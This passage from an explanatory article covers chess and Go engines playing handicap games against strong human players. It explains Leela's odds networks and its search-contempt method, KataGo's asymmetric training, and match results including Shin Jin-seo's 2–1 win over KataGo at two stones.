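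This changes the search, which starts from the network's move probabilities. An odds network gives higher probabilities to opponent moves that a person is likely to play, including natural mistakes. In the earlier example, the wrong replies to move B would get a substantial share of the first visits, so the search would rate B as promising. The standard network for piece odds is trained only with White as the stronger player, so when Leela gives odds as Black, a special version of the program swaps the colours before it runs the network.

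The procedure needs opponents that make human mistakes. A weakened ordinary engine is a poor substitute if it makes errors that people seldom make. The best-known alternative is Maia, which Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues present in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. Maia has the same kind of network as Leela, but the researchers trained it on games between people on Lichess to predict the move a person would play. They made nine versions, for players rated from 1100 to 1900, using 100 million games in total. Maia predicts the human move up to 53 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent for versions of Leela and 38 percent for versions of Stockfish. The Leela developers first used Maia and similar networks that imitate stronger players, then began to make their own.

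According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Leela uses Maia only in training, not during games, and Maia doesn't account for how much time the players have. Maia predicts how a typical player of a given rating would move, not how the specific opponent would. Gillen suggested that an odds engine could become even stronger by using its opponent's past games.

With this approach, the network may learn to exploit quirks of the imitation that people don't share. Kaufman also tests new networks mainly against human-like networks, which might miss the problem, so games with people are the real check. When the project gave its queen-odds bot a larger network in December 2025, the bot gained about 50 Elo against other bots and appeared to gain as much or more in early games with people. One regular opponent, who had played some 1,400 games against it, noticed no difference. This is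 unsurprising, because 50 Elo changes the expected score by only about seven percentage points.

### Search contempt

Even with odds networks, deeper search could make the engine weaker. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, reports that Leela's results at queen odds improved up to about 800 visits per move and then declined. The decline began at about 10,000 visits at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Past these points, the engine played more like one built for normal chess, so the developers had to cap the search to keep the bots playing their best.

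The earlier example shows why. Suppose that after 20 visits to the position following move B, the search has sent 14 to the refutation and 6 to other replies. B's average is then about 25 percent, which is right against a person who finds the refutation 70 percent of the time. But an ordinary search sends more and more of its visits to the opponent's best reply. After 1,000 visits it might have sent 990 to the refutation and 10 elsewhere, so B's average would fall to 2.8 percent and the engine would switch to A. The extra search makes B's average more accurate for a perfect opponent but less accurate for this person, who still misses the refutation 30 percent of the time.

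Joshi's method, search contempt, changes only how the search handles the opponent's turns. At each position where the opponent is to move, the search works as usual until the position has received a fixed number of visits. After that, it picks the opponent's replies at random in proportion to the visits each had received by then, however good or bad they turn out to be. With a limit of 20 in the example, about 70 percent of all later visits would go to the refutation and 30 percent to the mistakes, and B would stay near 25 percent. The additional visits still improve the engine's own moves in both cases. If the limit is infinite, the method is identical to ordinary search.

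Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Visits per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate with search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With search contempt, more computing power helps again. That result comes from games against one program, but Joshi also reports that the Leela bots, which adopted the method in February 2025, gained about 150 Elo against people online. Kaufman also called the method a major boost.

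The method can also lead the engine to blunder. If the program freezes the replies after very few visits, it may miss a refutation that any strong player would see. Joshi gives an example from a self-play game with a limit of five visits. The program pushed a pawn because the network rated the resulting position as almost exactly level, but the position was really worth −0.82 on a scale from −1 to +1. Mcgowan describes a later version that divides the visits between ordinary search, which catches most such blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies, with the share of sampling growing as the search continues. Even so, the search eventually refutes its own tricks and stops trying them. One possible fix is to have a human-like network run a separate search whenever it is the opponent's turn, so that the simulated person can't use everything the engine has found.

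Together, these changes produced an engine that plays patiently when it is losing. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that the bot, playing at queen-for-knight odds, often aimed for closed positions, where the person could hardly make progress without giving back material. When people beat it, they needed more than 70 moves on average. The Leela Chess Zero project found a similar pattern at rook odds in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela gradually reduced its deficit until a serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then usually won through further small errors.

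### KataGo's unequal games against itself

KataGo's developer Wu, who posts on Go forums as lightvector, described a training method that needs no model of human play in the thread *KataGo new run*. In a small share of KataGo's training games, one side gets up to eight times as many playouts as the other. That side starts at a disadvantage because its opponent receives either handicap stones or a large number of compensation points. The network receives an extra input indicating which side it is playing.

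The network soon learns that the side with more playouts wins more often than the position alone would suggest, especially when the position is messy. It therefore learns to complicate the game when it is the stronger side and to play solidly when it is the weaker one. The weaker side still plays the best moves it can find with less search. In a real handicap game, the program gives the network an input indicating that White is the stronger side and Black the weaker, without reducing either side's playouts, and the network's estimates change accordingly.

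Wu noticed a different style within days. Earlier versions had started games with large handicaps by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points, the intersections on the third line from both edges of the corner. The new version stopped doing this, although it still tended to play those moves in even games. Wu guessed that the invasions settled the corners too quickly and made the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

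A Leela odds network trains against a human-like network that doesn't adapt, so a trick that works once will keep working. In KataGo's training, the same network plays both sides, so the weaker side learns to avoid any trick that works too well. Wu wanted the network to learn general ways of using a computing advantage instead of memorising particular traps. He noted that the positions in which a shallow search goes wrong are often difficult for people too.

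But KataGo with few playouts is still a very strong player, and its mistakes are only a partial guide to human ones. In a comment on titotal's post, Wu called the handicap training fairly minor and said that KataGo still played too "honestly". He was fairly confident that top amateurs and professionals were better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker players, even though KataGo was stronger in normal games. He wrote that anyone building a strong handicap engine for Go should start by modelling human play from the millions of games available online.

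## Chess results when the engine starts with pieces missing

In 2020 an extra knight was more than a grandmaster needed to beat a top engine in rapid chess. By 2025 it was far from enough in fast games, even for the world's best players, though it could still be enough in slow ones. Chess players divide games by time per player into bullet (one or two minutes), blitz (about three to five), rapid (about ten to thirty) and classical (an hour or more).

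| Date | Engine and opponent | Handicap | Person's time | Score, person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Komodo v David Smerdon | Knight | 15'+10" | 5–1 |
| March 2024 | Leela v David Navara | Knight | 5'+3" to 3'+1" | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Leela v Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15'+10" | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Leela v Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3'+2" | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Leela v Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60'+30" | 4½–3½ |
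| January 2025 | Leela v Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3'+2" | ½–8½ |
| May 2025 | Leela v Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3'+2" | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Leela v Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3'+2" | 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | Leela v 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90'+30" | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Leela v Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3'+1" | 20–14 |

### Smerdon against Komodo

David Smerdon, a semi-retired Australian grandmaster, had not played a serious game for about three years when he faced Komodo, the 2019 world computer champion. According to Doggers's *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, their match was the first formal one on record in which a grandmaster took knight odds in rapid chess. Smerdon had Black in all six games. Komodo started three games without its queenside knight (from b1) and three without its kingside knight (from g1).

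About three-quarters of the forecasts favoured Komodo. But Smerdon reported before the match, in *Komodo vs Smerdon*, that Kaufman, who was then on the Komodo team, expected him to win 4–2. Kaufman gave his reasons in the forum thread *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match* (Laskos, 2020). Komodo had beaten the elite grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in fast rapid games, but with handicaps that averaged only about two pawns, and Kaufman valued a knight at nearly four pawns in the opening.

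Smerdon gave his extra piece back in the opening of the first game and lost. He won the next five, as he describes in *Knight Slays Dragon*. In the second game he gave up a pawn to exchange queens as early as he could. In the third he used almost a third of his time deciding to give up a good bishop and force another queen exchange. He concluded that he should always simplify, even when other moves were objectively stronger.

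On the second day, Smerdon played the Stonewall Dutch in every game. In this opening, Black's pawn chain blocks the centre, which limits tactics, protects the king and makes knights more useful relative to bishops. The usual drawback is a bishop stuck behind its own pawns, but Smerdon didn't mind because that bishop was effectively his extra piece. The fifth game took him 103 moves because he had exchanged into an endgame harder to win than he expected.

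Smerdon estimated Komodo's rating advantage at 900 points, which in normal chess would give it an expected score of 99.5 percent. Smerdon's 5–1 result corresponds to a 280-point rating advantage for him. If both figures are right, the knight was worth nearly 1,200 points to him at this speed, but six games are too few to measure its value precisely.

Komodo's successor, Dragon, scored 33 percent in three later matches against grandmasters at knight odds, compared with Komodo's 17 percent against Smerdon. Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten, according to Marcogio9.

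### Leela before and after its odds network

Leela played Navara on 30 March 2024 using its contempt setting but no odds network. In *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, Kaufman considered Navara the underdog at five minutes plus three seconds, because Leela had won 19, drawn three and lost two of its last 24 games at that speed against strong Lichess players. He added that Navara had more reason to play seriously than people playing for fun. Navara won both games at that speed.

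Navara had prepared by playing through more than 250 of Leela's games by hand. Sadler lists the rules Navara set himself: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. After two easy wins, Navara shortened the time control to make the match closer. In six games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, he won four, drew one and lost one. In two games with three minutes plus one second per move, he drew one and lost the other on time.

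Later that year, Leela used an odds network in an unofficial match against Lenderman, a grandmaster rated about 2500. Marcogio9 reports 14 wins for Leela, two draws and two losses in 18 games. The count in a message on the project's chat server is 19 wins, three draws and two losses. The counts are compatible if the second includes six more games, and Leela's score is about 85 percent in both. According to the message, Lenderman began to play too fast after ten games, so neither count reflects his best play at that time control.

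Awonder Liang, whose rating of 2687 was almost the same as Navara's, played Leela at knight odds in December 2024. According to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, the first side to win six games would win the match. The first games were at 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and Liang could ask for a different time control after every two games. He won one game, drew seven and lost six. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) adds that he lost six and drew four of the ten games at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move, so he won one and drew three of the other four.

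At 3'+2", Navara scored 75 percent against the old version and Liang scored 20 percent against the new one, a difference equivalent to about 430 rating points. Sixteen games by two players can't show how much of this came from the network rather than Navara's careful preparation, but Leela's later results against other grandmasters suggest that the improvement was large.

Benjamin still won the match in January 2025, played at an hour plus 30 seconds a move. He was 60 and rated 2473, well below his peak of 2620. Leela searched 20,000 positions per move, which took about a second. Benjamin won the first two games, and VnExpress reported that he reached a closed position with symmetrical pawns in both. Leela's only win came in the fifth game, after Benjamin miscalculated and lost a piece.

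The remaining five games were draws, though Benjamin had the better position in some of them. He was winning the fourth but allowed a draw by repetition. He also allowed repetition in the sixth and seventh while ahead in material, to protect his match lead. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman called the last game a miracle draw for Leela from a losing endgame.

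After the first three games of the match, the Leela team raised the search limit to 30,000 positions, and Leela scored three points in the next five games. Kaufman admitted that this could be a coincidence. Over the whole match, Leela's performance rating was about 2430.

### Top players at blitz speed

On 28 January 2025, the day after the Benjamin match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine blitz games against the same bot. He drew one and lost eight. By April, nine top-50 grandmasters had played about 180 blitz games at knight odds against Leela. They had drawn about 15 percent of the games and won none, according to Kaufman's reply to Ansari in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

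Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, played three matches against Leela in 2025. The first, at queen odds in bullet chess, was a tie. The second, in early May, was at knight odds with three minutes plus two seconds a move. Nakamura planned to play three games. He won the first, lost the next two, and decided to continue until he won again, but he never did. His final score over 16 games was one win, two draws and 13 losses. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) also reported this result.

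Nakamura's 12.5 percent was higher than the 4 percent that top-50 players had previously scored in 80 games against the same version, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* Nakamura talked to his audience throughout and hadn't prepared any openings. Kaufman thought that preparation and less talking would have helped somewhat, but noted that Nakamura regularly wins strong online tournaments while talking.

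The third match was played at rook odds and the same speed. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. By the rating formula, Leela performed 338 points above Nakamura at knight odds and 130 above at rook odds, so the larger handicap was worth about 210 points more. Nakamura also had White in eight of the 14 rook-odds games, although the side giving odds normally takes White. But Leela ran on a faster graphics card than in May, which Kaufman thought probably helped it modestly.

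Nakamura's result at rook odds was good for a grandmaster. Danny Gormally had lost to the same bot 29 to 1 in games with five minutes plus three seconds a move.

### Rook odds at classical speed

The rook-odds games described so far were all fast. On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela at a slower time control, with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Each played two games, and 31 of the 38 games were at rook odds. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. The 17 people who received rook odds were rated from 1900 to 2463 and included two international masters.

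Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five. Against an average rating of 2166, that gives a performance rating of

2166 + 400 × log₁₀(22/9) = 2321

Kaufman's report for Leela Chess Zero gives no margin of error, but the results allow a rough estimate. Leela averaged 0.71 points per game over 31 games, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the standard error is 0.068 (0.38 divided by the square root of 31). A 95 percent range for Leela's true average is therefore about 0.58 to 0.84 points per game, which corresponds to a performance rating between about 2220 and 2460. This estimate treats the games as independent, although most players appear twice, and assumes that the players' ratings were accurate. If these mostly young players were 100 points stronger than their ratings, the performance rating range would be 100 points higher.

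Leela's performance rating was 2417 in the 17 games against titled players and, by subtraction, about 2200 in the 14 against untitled players. Kaufman's explanation is that Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50 percent, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, and stronger ones play on. That may be true of the bots in general, but it doesn't fit the games in Jerusalem, where the untitled players drew three of 14 games and the titled players five of 17. With so few games, the rating difference could be due to chance.

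The five people who won did so by simplifying into winning endgames. One had a queen against a rook, with bishops on opposite colours, and took a long time to win. Leela's 18 wins came from complicated tactics, usually not from obvious blunders. Master-level players can find such tactics with enough time, but Leela kept the positions so chaotic that its opponents eventually missed something or ran short of time.

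Kaufman also checked the accuracy score that Lichess gives each player, which depends on how much each move reduces the player's winning chances. Nobody won with a score below 97 percent, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. He concluded that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfect play. It may require less precision than the scores suggest, because a player who is far ahead can choose second-best moves without hurting their winning chances much, so a comfortable lead itself helps keep the score high. Ansari often saw 99 percent after beating Leela at queen odds, despite playing obviously weak moves just to force exchanges.

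The other seven games were at different handicaps. The two players who won at rook odds in the first round, the top-rated international master and a player rated 2081, received only a knight in the second, and both lost. At two-knight odds, Leela won one game, drew three and lost one, a performance rating of 1743. Three of those games were against players aged 12 or 13, and one draw resulted from a computer crash when Leela had a promising position. Kaufman suspects that the break-even rating against established adult players is closer to 2000.

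### Queen for knight and two knights

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds. Entrants needed a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and had 16 hours to finish. Leela had White and took one to two seconds a move. It had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one trained for rook odds.

The first time control was three minutes with no added time, or a close equivalent. Leela scored over 86 percent in 300 games against several international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed three minutes plus one second per move, and strong players played more than 400 games at that speed. On 18 March Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. He scored 20–14 overall, including a losing record on his first day. He said that playing many bullet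 games against the queen-odds bots had helped him prepare.

The international master Felix Xie came closest of the others, with 25 points to Leela's 32. Two more international masters scored around 30 percent or slightly above. Nobody else came near that, including the grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the bot's performance at 3'+1" at about 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale and 2860 on Lichess. Two years earlier, it had estimated 2250 on Lichess for the same handicap in rapid games. The two Lichess figures are not directly comparable, because people play worse at blitz and Lichess uses different scales for blitz and rapid, but much of the 600-point rise must be real progress.

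A challenge at two-knight odds opened on 21 March 2026, with three minutes per game and no added time. The $300 prize would go to the first player with a winning record that included at least ten wins. Kaufman considered two knights a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight. He expected the winner would probably need to play at the level of a 2700 grandmaster, at least in blitz. His announcement came out as the challenge opened, so it doesn't include a result. In test games a few days earlier, with three minutes plus one second per move, the international master Kacper Drozdowski had beaten the bot convincingly, which he had not managed at queen for knight.

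In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves nothing because people make simple oversights at that speed, and he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players are much harder to persuade to play long games for modest prizes, and that computer cheating is harder to detect in those games. He agreed that the time control affects the result, and estimated that a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" plays about as well as an ordinary 2200 player at 30'+10".

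### Why the person's thinking time matters so much

Leela moves quickly at every time control, so longer time controls help only the person. In a 70-move game, a person has an average of about 4.6 seconds per move at 3'+2" and 107 seconds at 90'+30", 23 times as much.

For a person who starts a piece ahead, a small change in error rate has a large effect on the chance of keeping the advantage through a long game. Suppose one serious error is enough to spoil the win. A player with a 2 percent chance of such an error on each move has a 24 percent chance of getting through 70 moves without one. If more thinking time halves the risk to 1 percent, that chance rises to 49 percent. The example is simplified, since the risk varies from move to move and being a rook ahead leaves more room for error than being a knight ahead. But 70 moves is a realistic length, judging by the queen-for-knight games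 that people won.

Leela's style also increases time pressure. Positions with many pieces and several threats take longer to work out, so people use their time early and have to rush later moves. In the fourth game against Navara, Leela broke through when he had very little time left, although by objective measures his advantage had not shrunk. Kaufman makes a similar point about the queen-for-knight games, where a person may lose to a simple tactic, but often only because they had already used most of their time under pressure.

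One extra second per move can change who wins. By late January 2025, Leela had played 446 games at queen odds against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000, at one minute with no added time. It won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. According to Kaufman, the best players needed either one second added per move or two minutes instead of one to come out ahead. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela performed over 100 rating points better at the faster time controls than at three minutes plus one second per move. Part of that difference probably came from practice, since most of the slower games were against people who had already tried the faster ones.

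Kaufman estimated a 600-point gap between blitz and classical play at rook odds by comparing two groups of players. The blitz figure comes from 59 games since February 2025 against top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2714. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine. The difference from the classical result in Jerusalem is 588 points, roughly 100 more than the usual gap in normal chess, and Kaufman suggests that odds increase the effect of time.

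The evidence for that extra 100 points is weak. Leela's performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2417, and using that figure reduces the difference to 492. The margin of error for the Jerusalem result is also larger than 100 points, and no one played in both groups. The comparison does support a gap of several hundred points, which agrees with Navara's and Liang's results at different speeds.

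### Estimated break-even handicaps

Kaufman also uses the results to estimate what each piece is worth at the start of a game. If the pawn in front of the kingside bishop counts as 1, he puts a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at about 4 and a queen at 8. He regards the traditional values of 3, 3, 5 and 9 as endgame values. On his scale, rook odds are closer to knight odds than to two-knight odds. His classical break-even ratings are 2600 for knight odds, 2400 for rook odds and 2000 for two-knight odds, which fit the scale exactly at 200 rating points per unit. He derived both sets of figures largely from the same games, so the fit doesn't independently confirm the scale.

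Kaufman made nearly all the estimates in the table below, and he helps run the bots. In the thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he says he hosts them on his home computers, tunes their settings, writes their opening book and helps pay for their training. He has an interest in impressive results, but the games are public on Lichess, and his forecasts have been wrong in both directions. He underestimated Smerdon and Navara, then overestimated Liang at knight odds and Nakamura at rook odds, expecting close matches that Leela won clearly.

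Uri Blass, who organised and partly funded the Jerusalem event, is more sceptical about engines' chances in slow games. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, he guesses that the break-even handicap for top players at classical speed is between two pawns and a knight. He also thinks that people who broke even would learn from the experience and do better in a rematch. His guess is compatible with Kaufman's current estimates, because if a 2600 player breaks even at knight odds, the rating formula gives a 2750 player an expected score of about 70 percent at those odds. The two disagree about the future, because Kaufman expects Leela eventually to beat top players at rook odds in classical games.

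The ratings in the table are approximate FIDE ratings. For games with shuffled starting positions, Kaufman adds about 100 points to the classical figures.

| Person's strength | Person's time | Break-even handicap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's best | 1'+0" | Queen | 446 games against strong bullet players, and Nakamura's drawn match |
| World's best | 3'+2" | Slightly more than a rook | 59 games against top-50 players |
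| Nakamura | 10'+5" | Knight | Kaufman's guess, with no games at this speed |
| 2700 | 45'+30" | Knight | **Few games**: adjusted from the 90'+30" estimate |
| 2600 | 90'+30" | Knight | **Few games**: two in Jerusalem, and eight at 60'+30" against Benjamin |
| 2600 | 3'+1" | Queen for knight | More than 400 games |
| 2500 | 45'+30" | Rook | **Few games**: adjusted from the 90'+30" estimate |
| 2400 | 90'+30" | Rook | **Few games**: 31 in Jerusalem |
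| Slightly below 2400 | Blitz | Queen | Many online games |
| 2000 | 90'+30" | Two knights | **Few games**: five, with the result adjusted upwards |

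## Go results when the professional starts with extra stones

A two-stone handicap gives Black only one extra move. Black moves first in an even game anyway, so the handicap has the same effect as White passing after Black's first move. White also gives up the usual komi, except for half a point to prevent a draw.

### How much a stone is worth

The value of a stone can be worked out from komi. If fair komi is 7 points, the player who moves first on an empty board is 7 points ahead. Passing on that move would put the player 7 points behind instead, a loss of 14. A two-stone game is equivalent to White passing after Black's first move, so Black leads by 7 plus 14, or 21 points, minus any komi that White keeps.

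Estimates for real two-stone games are slightly lower. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, values two stones at 18 to 18.5 points when White keeps half a point of komi. Part of the difference may come from the scoring rules. Professional games in Korea normally use a komi of 6.5, which gives 19 points by the same arithmetic. One student who reviewed Efimenko's course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) also got an estimate of 19 points from an engine at home.

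Engines' own estimates of the winning chances in a handicap game are less useful. In the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, Uberdude (2018) reported that two engines estimated White's chances at two stones with full komi as 0.4 percent and 12 percent. Both engines had learned from games between equals, so neither figure predicts what happens when White is much stronger.

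Go players can adjust a handicap more finely than chess players can because Go is scored in points. The least a chess engine can give up is a pawn. Traditional Go handicaps also come in large steps. Black gains about 7 points by moving first without komi, and 13 or 14 more for each extra move. But the players can agree on any komi in between, or give komi to Black. Morse sometimes practises against KataGo with 35 extra points in an otherwise normal game.

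The student with the 19-point estimate would have preferred Shin to receive 19 points of komi instead of two stones. The estimated lead would have been the same, but the difficulty might have differed. An extra stone strengthens Black in one part of the board and leaves less room for fights there, whereas a game with extra komi starts on an empty board.

The final score also gives more information than a chess result. If Black starts 18 points ahead and wins by 5, White has gained 13 points during the game. A win at knight odds in chess doesn't show how much of the initial advantage the person lost.

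### The terms of the Shin–KataGo match

Shin and KataGo played on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026 in a television studio in Seoul, ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Professionals had played many casual handicap games against engines, but Morse says none had been a formal match with serious prize money. Shin received 50 million won (about $36,000) for each game and another 50 million won for each win. He also received a car for winning two games.

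Shin chose the handicap himself. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin said before the match that people can't beat AI in an even game but that three stones would give him the advantage. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead to the end.

Shin Jin-seo had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had no overall time limit but had to make each move within 20 seconds. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards linked together by the online Go platform Tygem. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, it could examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

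Two other settings helped Shin. KataGo had to stop calculating while he was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Many engines use that time to prepare their next move, which is called pondering. Morse says the organisers also turned down KataGo's handicap mode, which makes it play as the stronger side and complicate the game.

### Game one: an unfamiliar move

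KataGo played its second move near Shin's stone in the upper right corner, but one line further away than players usually do. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but he told reporters that it made his past month of preparation useless.

Morse thought at first that KataGo must be in handicap mode. Its search includes a little randomness, so it could have played the move under its normal settings, but he considered that extremely unlikely. By his account, Shin concluded that KataGo was playing to exploit him instead of looking for the best moves. Shin played too cautiously at first, then felt he had to make up for it and started a fight in the centre.

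Around Black's 103rd move, Shin tried to split White's groups in the centre and on the lower side, and the estimated win probability turned against him for the first time. KataGo then played a precise move in the lower right corner and captured five stones. Shin tried to recover at the top of the board, but fell further behind and resigned after 245 moves, with KataGo 28.8 points ahead. The score had swung by about 47 points, partly because Shin took risks when he was already losing.

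Shin still had 1 hour and 51 minutes on his clock when he lost, so running out of time wasn't the cause. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), he attributed the loss to his state of mind. Although he had started with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning, he was unsettled by the belief that he could never come back against an AI once he fell behind.

### Game two: filling a quarter of the board

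Shin used a different approach two days later. KataGo played at the 3-3 point in his lower right corner, and he answered with one of the longest known joseki (standard sequences of good moves for both sides). They played 53 moves in about five minutes, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. The sequence could have ended sooner, but Shin chose a more complex version, which settled about a quarter of the board.

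This helped Shin because he had memorised the sequence and could follow it without calculating, whereas professionals still make mistakes in it after years of study because it is so complicated. It also left less of the board for KataGo to catch up in. KataGo's search doesn't account for what its opponent has memorised. According to Morse, KataGo expected the complications to be hard for Shin. But it may not have planned this, since its ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find good replies. A simpler explanation is that KataGo rated the sequence about as highly as the alternatives, and that the sequence happened to suit a player trying to protect a lead.

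In the middle of the game, Shin cut White's large central group in two and started a fight, although he had planned to avoid one. Asia Today's *신진서, 현존 최강 AI ‘카타고’에 승리…“절단 수가 승착”* reported that move 160 increased his lead from six points to eight, but his estimated chance of winning slipped from 99 to 98 percent. A larger lead can be less safe if the player can still lose a big group of stones. His estimated chance of winning later fell to 89 percent.

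Shin later said that he had been seven or eight points ahead at that stage and would have played more safely if he had known how good his position was. Morse sees judging positions as the main difference between the two sides. He thinks Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games, but KataGo was much better at judging which of the resulting positions was best.

Shin won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours. KataGo had cut his starting lead by about 14 points, and he admitted that for a time he thought he would lose.

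### Game three: giving up points for safety

In the deciding game, KataGo started in a different part of the corner. Shin took 2 minutes and 25 seconds over his first reply and didn't play the one he knew best. He explained in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* that his usual reply had always led to similar games with a high win probability, but he wanted to try something new. He liked his position after the opening because he had enough territory and his stones were solid.

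Shin then played the quiet game he had planned from the start. In a fight in the upper right, he accepted a small loss to reduce the complications. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* reported that the commentator Park Jung-sang believed Shin knew how much he was giving up. By about move 80, Shin had surrounded a large area from the top of the board to the centre. He counted the score several times as he turned this area into territory, and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. The Korea Times put his lowest estimated win probability at 95 percent, while Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that it never fell below 99 percent.

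Shin had found in practice that he often lost his lead early when he fought back, and that KataGo also caught up when he compromised. He decided to defend and rely on KataGo always playing the move it rated highest. He thought KataGo was in a sense too perfect, because it didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. A human professional who is losing will often try a move that is objectively bad but hard to answer. The handicap mode is meant to make KataGo play more like this, so its absence may have suited Shin's plan particularly well.

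KataGo gained only about 7 points in this game, roughly the value of moving first. Morse noted that this seemed to imply that Shin could have kept the game close with no handicap except the absence of komi, but Morse rejected the idea as absurd. Shin said that in an even game he would have no lead to protect, so he would have to take risks and fight. He might therefore lose far more than 7 points.

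### What a 2–1 score can show

Shin said after the match that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The arithmetic supports him. If his true chance of winning each game is p, his chance of winning at least two games out of three is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Shin's true chance per game | Chance of at least two wins in three |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
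| 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% |

A player who wins only a quarter of such games would still win about one match in six. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for Shin's true win rate runs from 9 to 99 percent, so the score rules out little besides a very low win rate. This calculation assumes that the three games were independent and equally difficult, although Shin clearly changed his approach after the first.

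His practice results suggest a win rate below two in three. He told Seoul Shinmun that he had never won a two-stone game while preparing for the match, even against KataGo on weaker hardware with less time per move. He didn't say how many games he played or how much time he had, and he may have taken practice games less seriously. Still, those losses are evidence about his win rate, as are the three televised games.

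### Stones, time and preparation

KataGo gained about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. If those gains had stayed the same, Shin would have needed a starting lead larger than the gain to win each game, and he would have lost the second with a handicap of one full move. But both sides would have played differently from another starting position, so this shows only that he didn't win the second game with much to spare.

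The effect of time is harder to estimate. Shin used about 95 seconds a move in the first game and at least 100 in the second. Professionals who play casual games against engines online usually have a minute a move, so on average he used less than twice as much. Longer games also let him choose more freely when to think. He said he wouldn't have played the cut in the second game if he had been short of time. He finished the first and third games with more than an hour and a half unused, so a four-hour limit might not have changed either result.

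Shin believed that 20 seconds was enough for KataGo to find its best move every time. Morse is less sure, because people who ran KataGo for longer at home found different moves for it during the fight in the second game. He thinks KataGo might have won that game in handicap mode. Pondering, which means searching during the opponent's turn, would also have given KataGo up to about six times as long to search, though much of that time would have gone to moves that Shin didn't play.

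Preparation gave Shin the memorised corner in the second game and a good idea of how KataGo plays when it is behind, but his preparation failed in the first game as soon as KataGo departed from the expected moves. Morse says that the known flaw in KataGo's judgement of surrounded groups played no part in the match.

These effects can't be separated, because Shin had all the advantages in every game. To separate them, the organisers would need to run many games, changing one condition at a time. Morse has heard that they hope to hold a match every year, and that the next may keep the two stones but turn on both pondering and handicap mode. If Shin then lost, we still wouldn't know which of the two changes had made the difference.

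### Earlier two-stone games against FineArt

Before AlphaGo, programs received the extra stones when they played professionals. GameSpot's *Pro go player beaten by AI* reports that in 2008 the program MoGo, running on 800 processors, beat an 8-dan professional by 1.5 points with nine extra stones. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, two later programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, beat professionals of the top rank, 9 dan, with four or five extra stones.

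By 2018 professionals were taking a two-stone handicap against FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent. Any professional could challenge it on the Fox Go server, and it beat many of them. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90 percent of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. When people win, they usually win by half a point or a few points, which is why Shin's 11.5-point win impressed Morse so much.

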